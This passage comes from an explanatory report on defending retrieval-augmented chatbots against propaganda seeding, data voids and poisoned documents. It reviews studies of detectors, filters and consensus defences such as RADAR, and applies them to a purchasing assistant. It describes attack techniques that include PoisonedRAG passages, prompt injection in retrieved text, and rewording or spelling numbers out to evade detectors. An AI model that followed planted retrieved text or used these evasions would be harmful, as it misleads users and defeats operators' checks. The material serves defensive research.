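The results for individual chatbots also fit the web-search explanation poorly. The Decoder lists rates of repeating false claims that range from 10% for Claude and 17% for Gemini to 57% for Inflection's chatbot. Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 but repeated 47% of them a year later, although it had searched the web from the beginning. Something else must have changed, perhaps the choice of pages, the model or the claims themselves. Nobody ran the same chatbots on the same questions with search on and off, which would have settled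 the question.

### Why another team found 5%

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested NewsGuard's March result. On one day in April 2025, they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, running each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, five copied very specific claims from Pravda articles, and three concerned broad claims that major media had debunked. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site.

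The gap between 5% and 33% probably reflects other differences between the studies as well as the choice of questions. NewsGuard's five prompts produced 160 of the 416 answers. Even if all 21 supporting answers had come from those 160, the rate for them would have been 13%, although the five prompts might have been unusually easy.

The studies tested different chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues tested four, while NewsGuard's ten included several that did badly in its August audit. The studies also classified answers differently. Suppose a buyer asks the purchasing assistant about a false rumour and it replies, "Trade sites report that this supplier has recalled its pumps, but there is no official notice." NewsGuard would probably count this as misinformation, because the answer repeats the claim with only a caveat. Alyukov and colleagues would have classified it as "not supporting". A company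 that tests its own assistant has to decide in advance whether such an answer counts as a failure.

The 5% figure is less reliable than a sample of 416 suggests. There were only 13 different prompts, and for three of the chatbots, repeated runs agreed in 96–97% of cases, so most of the repeats added little information. The chatbots also differed widely. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 supporting answers, while nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot, which must have included one in almost a third of its answers.

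### Chatbots against search engines

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, produced with NewsGuard's help in 2026, examined whether a person would do better without a chatbot, which none of these figures shows. It used claims that had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery. Russia had shelled it, and every chatbot pointed out the false premise.

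On average the chatbots debunked about three quarters of the claims. They failed less often than search engines, even though the search engines had an easier test. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on the first page of results gave false information, so one accurate link was enough to pass, whether or not a user would have clicked on it.

The AI summaries shown above search results failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims. Microsoft Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half of the claims and failed to debunk most of those. Google objected that people rarely ask the questions tested and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context. The first objection applies to all four studies, because each began with known false claims and none measures how often ordinary users come across them.

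The results also can't be combined into a trend. The chatbots in NPR's test debunked about as many claims as those in NewsGuard's July 2025 audit, but the two studies used different questions and scoring. Even the ranking of products is unstable, since Gemini was the worst of four in April 2025 and among the best of ten that August. In every study, the chatbots repeated some of the false claims, but in at most about a third of their answers. Where studies compared products on the same questions, the results differed widely, so an operator has to test the product it uses on the subjects it covers.

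### Deliberate seeding and data voids

NewsGuard attributes the false answers to the Pravda network planting articles for AI systems to find. Much of the evidence about the network's purpose is circumstantial: its huge output, the search-engine optimisation that Viginum described, and its tiny human audience. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, also told a conference there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". NewsGuard says it has confirmed the aim. The researchers who named the tactic "LLM grooming" were more careful, referring to a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

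Alyukov and colleagues favor data voids as the explanation for the links to Pravda sites. When reliable sources have published little on a subject, a search returns whatever else there is, even if nobody planned it. All 34 links appeared in answers to the ten narrow prompts, and none appeared in the 96 answers about the three widely debunked claims. They also note that the Pravda network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, whereas a campaign aimed at voids would concentrate on obscure topics.

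This is good evidence about where the network's pages reach models, though only three prompts represent well-covered subjects. It is much weaker evidence against seeding, because both explanations predict the pattern that Alyukov and colleagues found. A planted page has to outrank genuine ones before a model can read it, so even deliberate mass seeding would mostly show up where there are few genuine pages.

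Data voids also explain the links better than they explain the false answers. Only four of the 21 answers that supported false claims cited a Pravda link as evidence. The other 17 may have drawn on different websites, the model's training or the wording of the question, and a chatbot may also use a page without citing it. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out the model inventing answers.

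The two causes can easily work together, because someone who invents an event also creates a void. No reliable outlet has written about something that didn't happen, so for the first hours or days only the invented version is available. In August 2025, six of ten chatbots repeated a fabricated story that the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". When a network publishes thousands of articles a day, its operators don't have to predict where the next void will open, because the network will already have pages there.

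Blocking the network's sites only partly helps. The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting them in March 2025 but later cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social platform. DFRLab, which investigates online influence campaigns, found in *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* that Wikipedia contributors had used the sites as sources, so the same claims also appeared on a more reputable site. Publishing accurate material addresses the other cause. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search companies work with news organisations to fill voids early, and pass any warning about thin results to the chatbot. A wider search can also help. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR about cases in which the only refutation was in Turkish and the chatbot found it.

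For the purchasing assistant, data voids are probably a bigger problem than propaganda. Large media organisations check claims about wars and presidents, but perhaps nobody outside the trade has written about a small pump manufacturer's safety record. A competitor would need only a few pages to dominate the search results, and the assistant would find no fact-check. The company can fill that void by keeping checked records on its suppliers in the index. Where it has no such records, the assistant should tell the buyer how few independent sources it found.

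## Checking new data before it is used

An operator can check new text before it enters the index and can affect answers. Few researchers have worked on this stage. Of the four corpus defences in the survey by Xu and colleagues, only two deal with admission and provenance, while the other two trace a bad answer to its source.

It makes sense to run the cheap checks first, so that the slow ones have less to read.

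### Where the text came from

The simplest check is to keep a list of approved sources and have the ingestion program set aside anything from elsewhere. Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommend monitoring for newly indexed documents from unlisted sources. A list catches pages that a crawler reached through a stray link and data from connectors that someone set up without permission. It doesn't catch a false post on an approved site, so operators should list specific accounts and folders instead of whole domains where they can. Text from approved sources arrives as fast as before, but a new supplier's notices have to wait until someone approves the supplier, which could take days.

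Some senders also sign their documents. The sender's software computes a code from the document and a secret key, and the recipient uses a matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text. A valid signature rules out impersonation and changes in transit, and checking it takes almost no time, but it does not show that the text is true. Patil (2026) points out in *RAGShield* that an insider with a valid key can alter a figure and sign the result, so checking only signatures stops that insider no better than having no defence. Signatures would also fail to stop the false bank notice from the pump manufacturer's hijacked account if the supplier feed signs whatever a logged-in user submits. Most web pages have no signature, so an operator that rejected all unsigned text would lose most of the web.

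The source and the signature together determine a trust level, which the system stores with each passage. The level can decide how strict the later checks are and how long doubtful text waits. It adds no delay itself, but it doesn't detect bad text either. It fails when text moves between sources, since a supplier's email pasted into the wiki takes on the wiki's level. Even text with a high level should go through the other checks. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) requires new text to pass both a source check and a content check, so a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on the other.

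### What the text contains

The next step is to remove text that people cannot see, such as white letters on a white page or zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest counting invisible characters, comparing the raw text with a standardised version, and measuring the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads) per character. The last measure helps because hidden characters break words into unusually many tokens. All of these steps have to happen before the data is converted to plain text, because conversion removes the evidence.

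These checks probably take milliseconds. They miss visible false statements, and they miss text inside images unless another program reads the images. Removing zero-width characters can also damage legitimate text, because Persian, Hindi and many emoji use some of them. Keeping the raw copy is safer because a reviewer can then see what the program removed.

Some detectors scan new data for commands addressed to a model. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on six document collections in *CleanBase*. PromptGuard missed almost no passages containing explicit commands, but it flagged 27.9% of clean documents on average, and 57.5% in one collection. DataSentinel flagged 0.4% of clean documents but missed 19–70% of the explicit commands, depending on the attack. PromptGuard missed 35.6% of PoisonedRAG passages, which work without a command, and DataSentinel missed 98.4%.

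A policy wiki is hard for such scanners to check because policies consist largely of instructions ("submit the form before ordering"). Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate instructions can be indistinguishable from malicious ones. Scanners also differ in speed. DataSentinel was slow enough that Jin and colleagues ran it on samples of 5,000 clean documents from the large collections instead of on the full collections.

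*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) judges filters that look for garbled wording largely ineffective against newer poisoned text, which reads fluently. Similar filters also failed in the Cornell study.

### What changed since the last snapshot

A new version of a document can pass all these checks and still contain a wrong number. A program can catch this by comparing the numbers themselves with those in the previous snapshot. Comparing the embeddings of the two versions doesn't work. When Patil changed a tax deduction from $22,500 to $72,500, the embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 out of a possible 1. Across 174 altered passages, large changes to a number moved the embedding no further than small ones.

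Patil's system, RAGShield, extracts each figure with what it refers to, for example (standard deduction, single filer, 15,000, dollars). It then compares the figure with the value other passages give for the same item. If they all give $15,000 and the new text gives $15,500, the system flags the new text. It also keeps a calendar of when each government agency normally changes its figures, and flags changes at other times. The check takes about 7 milliseconds per document.

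Patil tested the system on 2,742 passages from five publications of the US tax agency, with 430 altered figures. It caught all 430, while a check based on embeddings missed 82%. Patil altered only figures that appeared in at least two passages, which made the test easier because there was always a correct copy to compare with. In a separate test, attacks designed to evade the system succeeded about 31% of the time, for example by spelling the number out in words. The reported false-alarm rate of zero means little, since it comes from 100 Wikipedia passages that contained no government figures to check.

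For the purchasing assistant, a comparison of this kind would flag the false bank notice because three earlier notices give a different bank account. It would also flag a genuine change of bank. A calendar wouldn't help much, because suppliers can change prices and banks at any time. Someone has to review the flagged change before the assistant uses it.

### Holding doubtful text

How much a delay matters depends on the source. A wiki edit already waits up to a day for the nightly run, so a check that takes an hour makes little difference. The same delay matters more for a supplier notice, which would otherwise reach the model within seconds or minutes.

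Xu, Zhou and colleagues compared four ways of admitting text while a checking program works through its queue. They fed poisoned and clean items into an index, simulated a backlog of checks, and counted how often test questions retrieved poisoned items.

| Policy | Poisoned retrievals (median) | When clean text appears |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 49 | At once |
| Show now, check later | 35 | At once |
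| Show now, hide after 1 second unless the text has passed | 7 | Within 3 milliseconds, then a typical gap of 5.3 seconds |
| Check before showing | 0 | After 6.3 seconds |

Repeating the test with real newsgroup posts gave almost the same counts. Without the backlog, checking text before use delayed clean text by only 0.62 seconds, and the time limit made no difference because the checks finished before it ran out.

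The time limit works only if the program that hides expired text runs separately from the checks. When both shared a queue with a fiftyfold backlog, unchecked text stayed visible for 50 times the limit. Even with separate programs, the index needs a moment to stop returning the text, so the longest possible exposure is

E ≤ T + δ

where T is the time limit and δ the delay in hiding. In one database setup δ reached about 0.43 seconds, which stretches a one-second limit to 1.43.

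The policy comparison assumed a checker that never makes mistakes. Xu, Zhou and colleagues also built a real detector, which caught 125 of 128 poisoned texts of the kind they designed it for, but only 4 of 64 of a different kind. It also rejected 65 of 320 clean texts (20%). Once a poisoned text passes the check, the time limit no longer applies to it.

Human review takes hours, so how long the purchasing assistant holds a notice should depend on the harm a false one could do. A recall notice could go live immediately, labelled "unconfirmed", because a false one delays an order, while holding back a genuine one might put faulty pumps into use. A change of bank details should wait until someone has phoned the supplier, even if that takes two days. Meanwhile, the assistant should tell buyers that a change is pending, so that nobody pays into an account that may have closed.

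### Watching the whole index update

Some attacks use documents that look normal individually. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore propose monitoring the list of changes that each index update produces. Their position paper has no experiments, but other groups have tested some of the signals they propose.

The simplest warning signal is a sudden rise in additions or deletions. If the wiki normally gains 200 passages a night and one night gains 5,000, someone may be flooding it, or a department may have moved its files. Another signal is one source supplying too much of the new text. Nobody appears to have measured how well either signal works. Neither would catch a single well-written malicious passage, and the second would miss posts that an attacker spread over several platforms.

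Near-duplicates have better evidence behind them. Attackers who plant several passages for one question tend to make them alike, and CleanBase, the detector that Jin and colleagues built, looks for this. It links each document to the ten with the closest embeddings, then keeps only the links whose similarity exceeds

τ = μ + 2.5σ

where μ is the average similarity in a sample of the links and σ their standard deviation. It flags any group of three or more documents that all link to one another. On average it missed 5.7% of PoisonedRAG passages and wrongly flagged 1.9% of clean documents. Deleting everything it flagged cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on HotpotQA from 97% to 6%.

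CleanBase can't detect an attack that uses only one or two documents. It also missed 34% of the passages when the attacker had access to the retriever and tuned each passage separately. Jin and colleagues argue that deleting some clean documents does little harm because their collections repeat the same facts. That may not hold for supplier notices, which often look alike because they follow one template, but each give a different price.

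Shifts in embeddings are meant to reveal slow poisoning of a whole subject. In an example from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, new documents about security keep including the phrase "disable firewall" until the average embedding for the subject drifts towards unsafe advice. Patil's results suggest that this signal would miss altered numbers entirely. The detector built by Xu, Zhou and colleagues partly tests the idea, because one of the things it uses is the distance between a new text's embedding and its nearest neighbours. It did badly on the unfamiliar attack.

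The remaining signal is a document that keeps turning up for unrelated questions. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), from Cisco and Tel Aviv University, describes a scanner for this that runs thousands of sample queries, counts how often each item appears in the top 20 results, and compares that count with the median. The scanner also measures how evenly each item's appearances are spread across subjects, which raised the share of planted items it found by 10 to 20 percentage points. In tests on two image collections of about 5,000 items, each with ten planted items, nine of the planted items were among the ten highest-scoring and all ten were among the top twenty.

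An item aimed at a single subject can escape a scan of the whole collection. When Habler and colleagues added 15 harmless items that matched almost any query, these took all the top places and the scan found none of the ten planted items. It found all ten when the researchers limited the queries to the targeted subject. A PoisonedRAG passage, written for one question, would probably not stand out in the scan. The scanner works on an existing index and can't yet check documents as they arrive.

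### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 50,000 passages change each day and five of them are poisoned. A detector catches 90% of poisoned passages and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones.

True alerts: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

False alarms: 49,995 × 0.01 ≈ 500

Share of alerts that are real: 4.5 / 504.5 ≈ 0.9%

At two minutes per alert, the review would take about 17 hours a day. People who see more than 100 false alarms for every real one will probably start approving everything.

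Several of the detectors tested so far would do worse. The next table applies their measured rates to the same 50,000 passages, using PoisonedRAG-type attacks. The CleanBase figures assume that all five poisoned passages target the same question.

| Detector | Poison caught | Clean text flagged | True alerts a day | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 64.4% | 27.9% | 3.2 | 13,949 |
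| DataSentinel | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.1 | 200 |
| CleanBase | 94.3% | 1.9% | 4.7 | 950 |
| Xu, Zhou and colleagues' detector | 97.7% | 20.3% | 4.9 | 10,155 |

Trust levels narrow the search. Suppose 5,000 of the changed passages, including four of the five poisoned ones, come from low-trust sources, meaning those that outsiders can write to. Reviewing only the alerts from these sources removes nine tenths of the false alarms.

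Requiring two signals to agree helps even more. Suppose a second detector catches 80% of poisoned passages and flags 2% of clean ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's. The options then compare as follows:

| Rule for raising an alert | Poison caught, out of 5 | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector, all sources | 4.5 | 500 | 0.9% |
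| First detector, low-trust sources only | 3.6 | 50 | 6.7% |
| Both detectors, all sources | 3.6 | 10 | 26% |
| Both detectors, low-trust sources only | 2.9 | 1 | 74% |
| Either detector, all sources | 4.9 | 1,490 | 0.3% |

Each change that raises the share of real alerts also causes more poisoned passages to be missed. If the rules apply only to low-trust sources, the fifth poisoned passage goes unchecked, and it might be the notice from a hijacked supplier account and do the most damage. The 26% depends heavily on the two detectors making unrelated mistakes. If templated notices trigger both, and the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms, 250 false alarms remain and only 1.4% of alerts are real. An operator could call in a reviewer only when two signals agree, and mark the passage as unverified when there is a single alert.

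Another option is to review a fixed number of passages each day, starting with the highest scores. Habler and colleagues discuss a budget of 0.1%, or 50 passages a day in this example. If five passages a day are poisoned, at most 10% of those reviews could find one. In their image tests, 90% of the top ten items were planted, but planted items were more common, at one in 500 compared with one in 10,000 here.

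Their scan of a million clean web passages is more encouraging. No passage scored above 10, while planted items in the earlier tests scored 13 to 17, so a fixed cut-off at 10 would have raised no false alarms. However, the planted items came from much smaller collections, and scores from different collections may not be comparable.

### Checks while the user waits

With live web search, the system retrieves a page after the user asks a question and has to finish any checks before it answers. A person can't review the page in time, and if the page is new to the system, there is no earlier version to compare it with. The system can still check the source against a list, remove hidden text and run quick pattern scans.

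TRIS, the filter that Bin Munir and colleagues built, also works at question time, though they tested it on stored collections and not on the live web. It takes the 50 passages that the retriever found and filters them in up to three steps:

1. It computes new embeddings with a different model from the retriever's, sorts the passages into three clusters and keeps the largest.
2. It discards passages whose first 20 tokens nearly repeat the question.
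3. It asks a language model to answer from memory, and drops passages that strongly contradict that answer without evidence of a genuine update. By default this step runs only when the other two disagree.

| Question set | Attack success without TRIS | Attack success with TRIS | Correct answers under attack, without TRIS | Correct answers under attack, with TRIS | Correct answers with no attack |
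|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 33% | 74% | 76% |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 13% | 58% | 74% |
| MS-MARCO | 64% | 4% | 32% | 76% | 82% |

Most of the improvement on Natural Questions came from the check for repeated questions, which alone reduced the attack's success rate to 4%. When Bin Munir and colleagues reworded the copy of the question in each PoisonedRAG passage, the attack succeeded 32% of the time against the two quick steps. Running the language-model step on every question reduced this to 15%. In smaller tests, two older filters did about as well as TRIS once the team had tuned them properly.

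The two quick steps take about 12 milliseconds per question, while the language-model step adds 16 to 19 seconds, a long wait for someone using a chat assistant. The language-model step also depends on what the model already knows. On ten questions about events after the model's training, it couldn't judge any of the passages and kept them all. A question about a supplier's new bank account would pose the same problem.

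Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest running fast, fixed checks on everything and sending only risky or ambiguous text to a language model. An operator can also check some pages in advance. If the purchasing assistant keeps retrieving the same supplier pages, the company can fetch them on a schedule and run the full set of checks. The assistant can then answer from the checked copies, though its answers will be a little less current. It needs the live web only for questions that the stored pages don't cover, and it can label what it finds there as unchecked.

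### Official guidance

In 2026, Singapore published TR 147, a technical reference on securing these systems. According to Singapore Standards eShop's *Cybersecurity practices for large language model applications* (2026), it applies to organisations that develop, deploy, integrate or maintain such systems, including those that outsource the work. It covers risks from datasets and integration environments as well as from models, and organisations can adapt its recommendations to their size and tolerance for risk. Zhang, Wang and colleagues use threat categories that follow TR 147, including live data poisoning. Their list of ingestion checks is therefore a reasonable guide to the threats TR 147 covers, but not to its exact recommendations.

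Singapore's Cyber Security Agency also issued an addendum on AI agents on 17 June 2026, with practical measures for organisations that run them. Rajah & Tann Asia's *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the addendum is neither mandatory nor exhaustive. A manufacturer that buys its purchasing assistant from a vendor should therefore write the checks it wants into the contract, including who may add a source to the approved list and which changes a person must approve.

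## Limiting the harm when a bad document is retrieved

Ingestion checks miss some false text, and a live web search leaves little time for checking. An operator therefore has to assume that the model will sometimes read a bad document. The system can still compare that document with the others it retrieved, and ordinary software can limit what the model does with its conclusions.

### One answer per document

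A model normally reads all the retrieved passages together, so one persuasive passage can affect how it reads the rest. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed a system called RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. The model answers the question once for each passage or small group of passages, without seeing the others. The system then counts how many answers contain each keyword, so repeating a keyword within a planted passage doesn't raise its count. The model writes its final answer from the frequent keywords alone.

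For some questions, this design can guarantee that planted passages won't change the answer. Suppose each passage counts as one vote on a multiple-choice question, and the attacker controls one of ten retrieved passages. If the nine genuine passages split 6 to 3, the attacker can only make it 6 to 4, so no planted text can change the result. In general, the winning answer is safe if its lead among the genuine passages is larger than the number of planted ones. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack and could guarantee a correct answer for 38%. Against PoisonedRAG and prompt injection, it cut the attack success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

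Keywords lose much of the detail that a long answer needs. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts with one answer per document, but then passes the answers to a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small model that estimates whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither. ReliabilityRAG keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, and the language model then reads those documents in full. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with the higher-ranked documents. When GPT-4o-mini wrote short biographies without an attack, it scored 80 out of 100 with ReliabilityRAG, 61 with RobustRAG and 81 with no defence. With an injection in the lowest-ranked of ten documents, it scored 79 with ReliabilityRAG and 10 with no defence.

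Shen and colleagues proved that the kept set is very likely to be clean if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents, the NLI model makes few enough mistakes, and the number of documents is large. With a perfect NLI model, the method would work for any share below half.

The two groups disagree about ranking. Shen and colleagues treat a high rank as a sign of reliability, because search companies have fought manipulation for decades. Xiang and colleagues assume that attackers can manipulate both ranks and timestamps, so they use neither. Trusting the rank is reasonable for a large web search engine, but less so for the purchasing assistant's index of supplier notices, where the rank mostly reflects how closely a text resembles the question.

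Both methods need the genuine documents that answer the question to outnumber the planted ones, which is hard to ensure. Zhao and colleagues' one-passage attack still succeeded against a defence of the RobustRAG type for 43% of questions on Natural Questions, 39% on HotpotQA and 20% on MS-MARCO, about half the undefended rates. A likely reason is that many genuine passages in a search result are on the right subject but don't answer the question, so they add no votes for the correct answer.

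### How RADAR chooses documents

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG start afresh with every question. If the documents change overnight, neither takes any account of yesterday's answer. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, presented a defence at the machine-learning conference ICML that does. It sorts the current documents in four steps:

1. The language model writes a short answer from each document alone, and RADAR discards documents that don't help with the question.
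2. An NLI model scores each pair of answers for entailment (M) and contradiction (C), from 0 to 1. RADAR combines the scores for the two directions so that the result is high only if both are high.
3. Each document gets a centrality score v, also from 0 to 1, which is high if its answer agrees with other answers that have wide support.
4. RADAR labels every document "keep" or "drop" in the way that gives the lowest total cost.

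Chen and colleagues call this total cost the energy:

E(y) = Σ [yᵢFᵢ + (1 − yᵢ)Sᵢ] + Σ Mᵢⱼ|yᵢ − yⱼ|

The label yᵢ is 1 if RADAR keeps document i and 0 if it drops it. Sᵢ is the cost of dropping the document, Fᵢ is the cost of keeping it, and Mᵢⱼ is the cost of keeping one of two documents that agree while dropping the other. The second sum runs over all pairs. The two costs for a single document are

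Sᵢ = vᵢ · e^(−i/k)

Fᵢ = Σ Cᵢⱼvⱼ / Σ vⱼ, summed over the other documents j

where i is the document's rank and k the number of documents. Dropping a document is therefore expensive if it ranks high and agrees with the consensus. Keeping it is expensive if it contradicts documents that agree with the consensus.

Take the false bank notice again, and suppose it ranks first, above three correct notices. Suppose also that the correct notices agree with one another at 0.9, and that the false one contradicts each of them at 0.9 and agrees with them at only 0.05. The correct notices then have a centrality of 1 and the false one 0. Four of the possible choices cost the following:

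| Documents kept | Total cost |
|---|---|
| The three correct notices | 0.15 |
| All four | 0.90 |
| None | 1.45 |
| Only the false notice | 2.50 |

RADAR keeps the three correct notices, although the false one ranks first.

With 50 documents, there are about 10¹⁵ ways to assign the labels, too many to try one by one. RADAR builds a network with a "keep" point at one end, a "drop" point at the other and the documents in between. Each document is linked to the keep point with weight S, to the drop point with weight F and to the other documents with weights M. The minimum cut is the set of links with the smallest total weight whose removal leaves no path between the two ends. It gives exactly the labels with the lowest energy, and a standard algorithm finds it in a few milliseconds. RADAR then removes any remaining answer that has little in common with the rest, and the model writes the final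 answer.

### Carrying the previous answer forward

When the system answers the same question again later, RADAR adds its previous answer to the network as a further point, the memory node. The link between this node and the keep point has the weight

w = pL / (pL + (1 − p)(1 − L))

where p is the prior support, meaning how strongly the earlier documents backed the old answer on average, and L is how strongly the new ones do. If the prior support was 0.8 and the new support is only 0.3, the weight is

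w = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) ≈ 0.63

The old answer therefore keeps much of its weight even though most of the new evidence no longer supports it. New support of 0.5 would have left the weight at 0.8, and the weight would drop below 0.5 only if new support fell below 0.2. A matching formula uses contradiction scores to set the weight of the link to the drop point. If the prior conflict was 0.1 and the new conflict is 0.7, that weight is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27) ≈ 0.21.

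RADAR can drop the old answer even though 0.63 is more than 0.21, because these are only two of the link weights in the network, and the memory node also has a link to every new document. Suppose that three of ten new documents agree fully with the old answer, while the other seven contradict it and agree with one another. RADAR keeps the group of seven and drops the three. Keeping the old answer would then carry a penalty of 0.21, plus 3 for separating it from the three documents that support it, or 3.21 in all. The penalty for dropping it is only 0.63, so RADAR drops it.

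The formula is Bayes' theorem with a strong simplification. Chen and colleagues assume that if the old answer is wrong, the chance of seeing support L is 1 − L. The formula does not account for who wrote the documents or whether they have a common source. RADAR also calculates p anew each time from only the latest answer and the latest documents, so an answer that has stood for ten years gets no more credit than one that has stood for a year.

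### When a real change looks like an attack

In this example, the supplier may have changed banks, in which case seven of the ten documents are correct and three are out of date. It is also possible that an attacker published the seven and the three older ones are right. If the texts and their order are the same in both cases, every entailment score, contradiction score and link weight is identical, so RADAR must give the same answer. The four bank notices pose the same problem.

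Like CleanBase, *GuardRAG* (2026) removes suspiciously tight groups of similar documents, but it does so after retrieval. RADAR would tend to keep such a group. Either choice can be right, depending on whether genuine documents on the subject usually repeat one another. *RAGSentinel* (2026) looks for a consensus in the model's internal states instead of in its answers. It kept attack success at or below 11% for two types of attack, but a consensus inside the model doesn't show who wrote the documents either.

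### The test on changing answers

To test RADAR, Chen and colleagues collected 500 questions such as "Who is the President of the United States?" and retrieved the top 50 web pages for each question in each of several years. They then added either a prompt injection or a false document at rank 1, 25 or 50. The questions were meant to have answers that change over time, but 22.2% of the answers never changed.

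The main test compared RADAR with an undefended system and four other defences: RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG, AstuteRAG and InstructRAG. AstuteRAG combines the retrieved text with the model's own knowledge, and InstructRAG has the model explain which passages are useful before it answers. The undefended system and the four other defences received all the documents from earlier years along with the new ones. The language model was DeepSeek. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, followed by the attack success rate.

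| Attack | No defence | AstuteRAG | InstructRAG | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 73 | 73 | 68 | 71 | 74 |
| Injection, rank 1 | 12 / 87 | 54 / 13 | 61 / 34 | 61 / 19 | 54 / 43 | 64 / 18 |
| Injection, rank 25 | 30 / 67 | 63 / 9 | 66 / 29 | 67 / 10 | 68 / 9 | 70 / 9 |
| Injection, rank 50 | 19 / 79 | 59 / 10 | 60 / 35 | 67 / 8 | 69 / 6 | 70 / 6 |
| False document, rank 1 | 26 / 53 | 48 / 17 | 53 / 25 | 45 / 34 | 54 / 28 | 64 / 18 |
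| False document, rank 25 | 35 / 43 | 58 / 11 | 55 / 25 | 66 / 11 | 68 / 8 | 69 / 7 |
| False document, rank 50 | 31 / 47 | 58 / 10 | 56 / 24 | 67 / 9 | 68 / 5 | 70 / 6 |

With an injection at rank 1, RADAR reduced attack success from 87% to 18% and raised accuracy from 12% to 64%. It had the highest accuracy in every row, but AstuteRAG had lower attack success for both attacks at rank 1, and ReliabilityRAG had slightly lower attack success at rank 50. However, about a third of AstuteRAG's answers under injection at rank 1 were wrong but didn't match the attacker's chosen answer.

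In a second test, the other defences received only their previous answer instead of all the old documents. Without an attack, InstructRAG then answered 83% of questions correctly and RADAR 74%. Injections again succeeded less often against AstuteRAG than against RADAR, at 8% and 18% respectively for rank 1, with a narrow difference at rank 25. RADAR was still the most accurate under attack. On these figures, InstructRAG would give more correct answers overall unless injections reached a minimum share of the questions, which ranged from 25% to 59% depending on the injection's rank. A manufacturer might still prefer RADAR, because an answer that an attacker has chosen can do far more damage than an ordinary mistake.

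It is less clear how much the memory node contributed. Without an attack, a version of RADAR that treated each year separately scored 54% and the full version scored 74%. Chen and colleagues credit the dynamic design for the difference, but the answers changed between neighbouring years 68% of the time, so last year's answer would usually have been wrong. Unlike the other version, the full version writes its final answer from the short answers, and its prompt forbids the model from correcting them even if they look outdated. The questions don't name a year, so this instruction alone could have stopped the model from giving today's president as the answer for 2015.

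Planting more documents quickly weakens the defence. In a separate test on RealtimeQA with 50 documents, one injection at rank 1 succeeded against RADAR 5% of the time. Injections at ranks 1, 2 and 3 together succeeded 30% of the time against RADAR and 25% against RobustRAG, although they made up only 6% of the documents. As with the one-passage attacks, the likely reason is that few of the other 47 documents gave a usable answer.

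Chen and colleagues describe such a failure on the question of who won the FIFA Men's World Cup. For 2015, the search returned only one informative document, and the attack replaced it. For 2016, the search also returned one informative document, but the planted document outweighed it, and the memory node helped to keep the old answer. The data contain an error here, since the listed winners, Barcelona and Real Madrid, won the Club World Cup. A false report about a little-known supplier would also have few documents competing with it.

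RADAR is also slow. With 50 documents, it took 87 seconds per question in this test, compared with 2 seconds for the undefended system. It spent almost all of that time writing one answer per document. An operator could generate these answers in parallel, but would still pay for every one.

### Agreement from a single author

Asking several different models does not necessarily improve on these methods. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models from different companies the same retrieved passages. Agreement among the models reached 96% while attack success approached 99%, because the same planted text misled all of them. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that reading passages separately gives some independence, but using different models on the same passages doesn't.

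Reading passages separately doesn't help if the same person wrote them. In *Socrates-RAG*, Zhao, Zou and Liu (2026) built 48 fictional cases in which several coordinated pages supported the same false answer. The official record that settled the question was in the searchable collection but not among the first results. RobustRAG gave a wrong answer in all 48 cases. Because the researchers designed the cases so that RobustRAG could not succeed, the result shows a limit of comparing documents, not a failure rate to expect in use.

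The system could then run two more searches per question. With ordinary follow-up queries, it answered 38 of the 48 cases correctly. It answered 45 correctly when it first worked out which unresolved fact would decide between the competing answers and searched for that. All of the difference came from cases that needed two steps, such as finding a docket that named an archive and then searching that archive's records. If three web pages state that a supplier has passed its audit, the purchasing assistant could likewise find the certificate number and look it up in the auditor's register. The method can't help if the deciding record isn't in any source the assistant can search, which is probably the case for a new bank account.

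### Fixing the plan and tracking the data

Comparing documents makes false answers less likely, but the damage from those that remain depends on what the system can do without human involvement. CaMeL, a 2025 design, limits the damage by separating choosing which steps to take from reading untrusted text. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's three parts: a planning model that receives only the user's request, a reading model that has no tools, and a program that carries out the plan.

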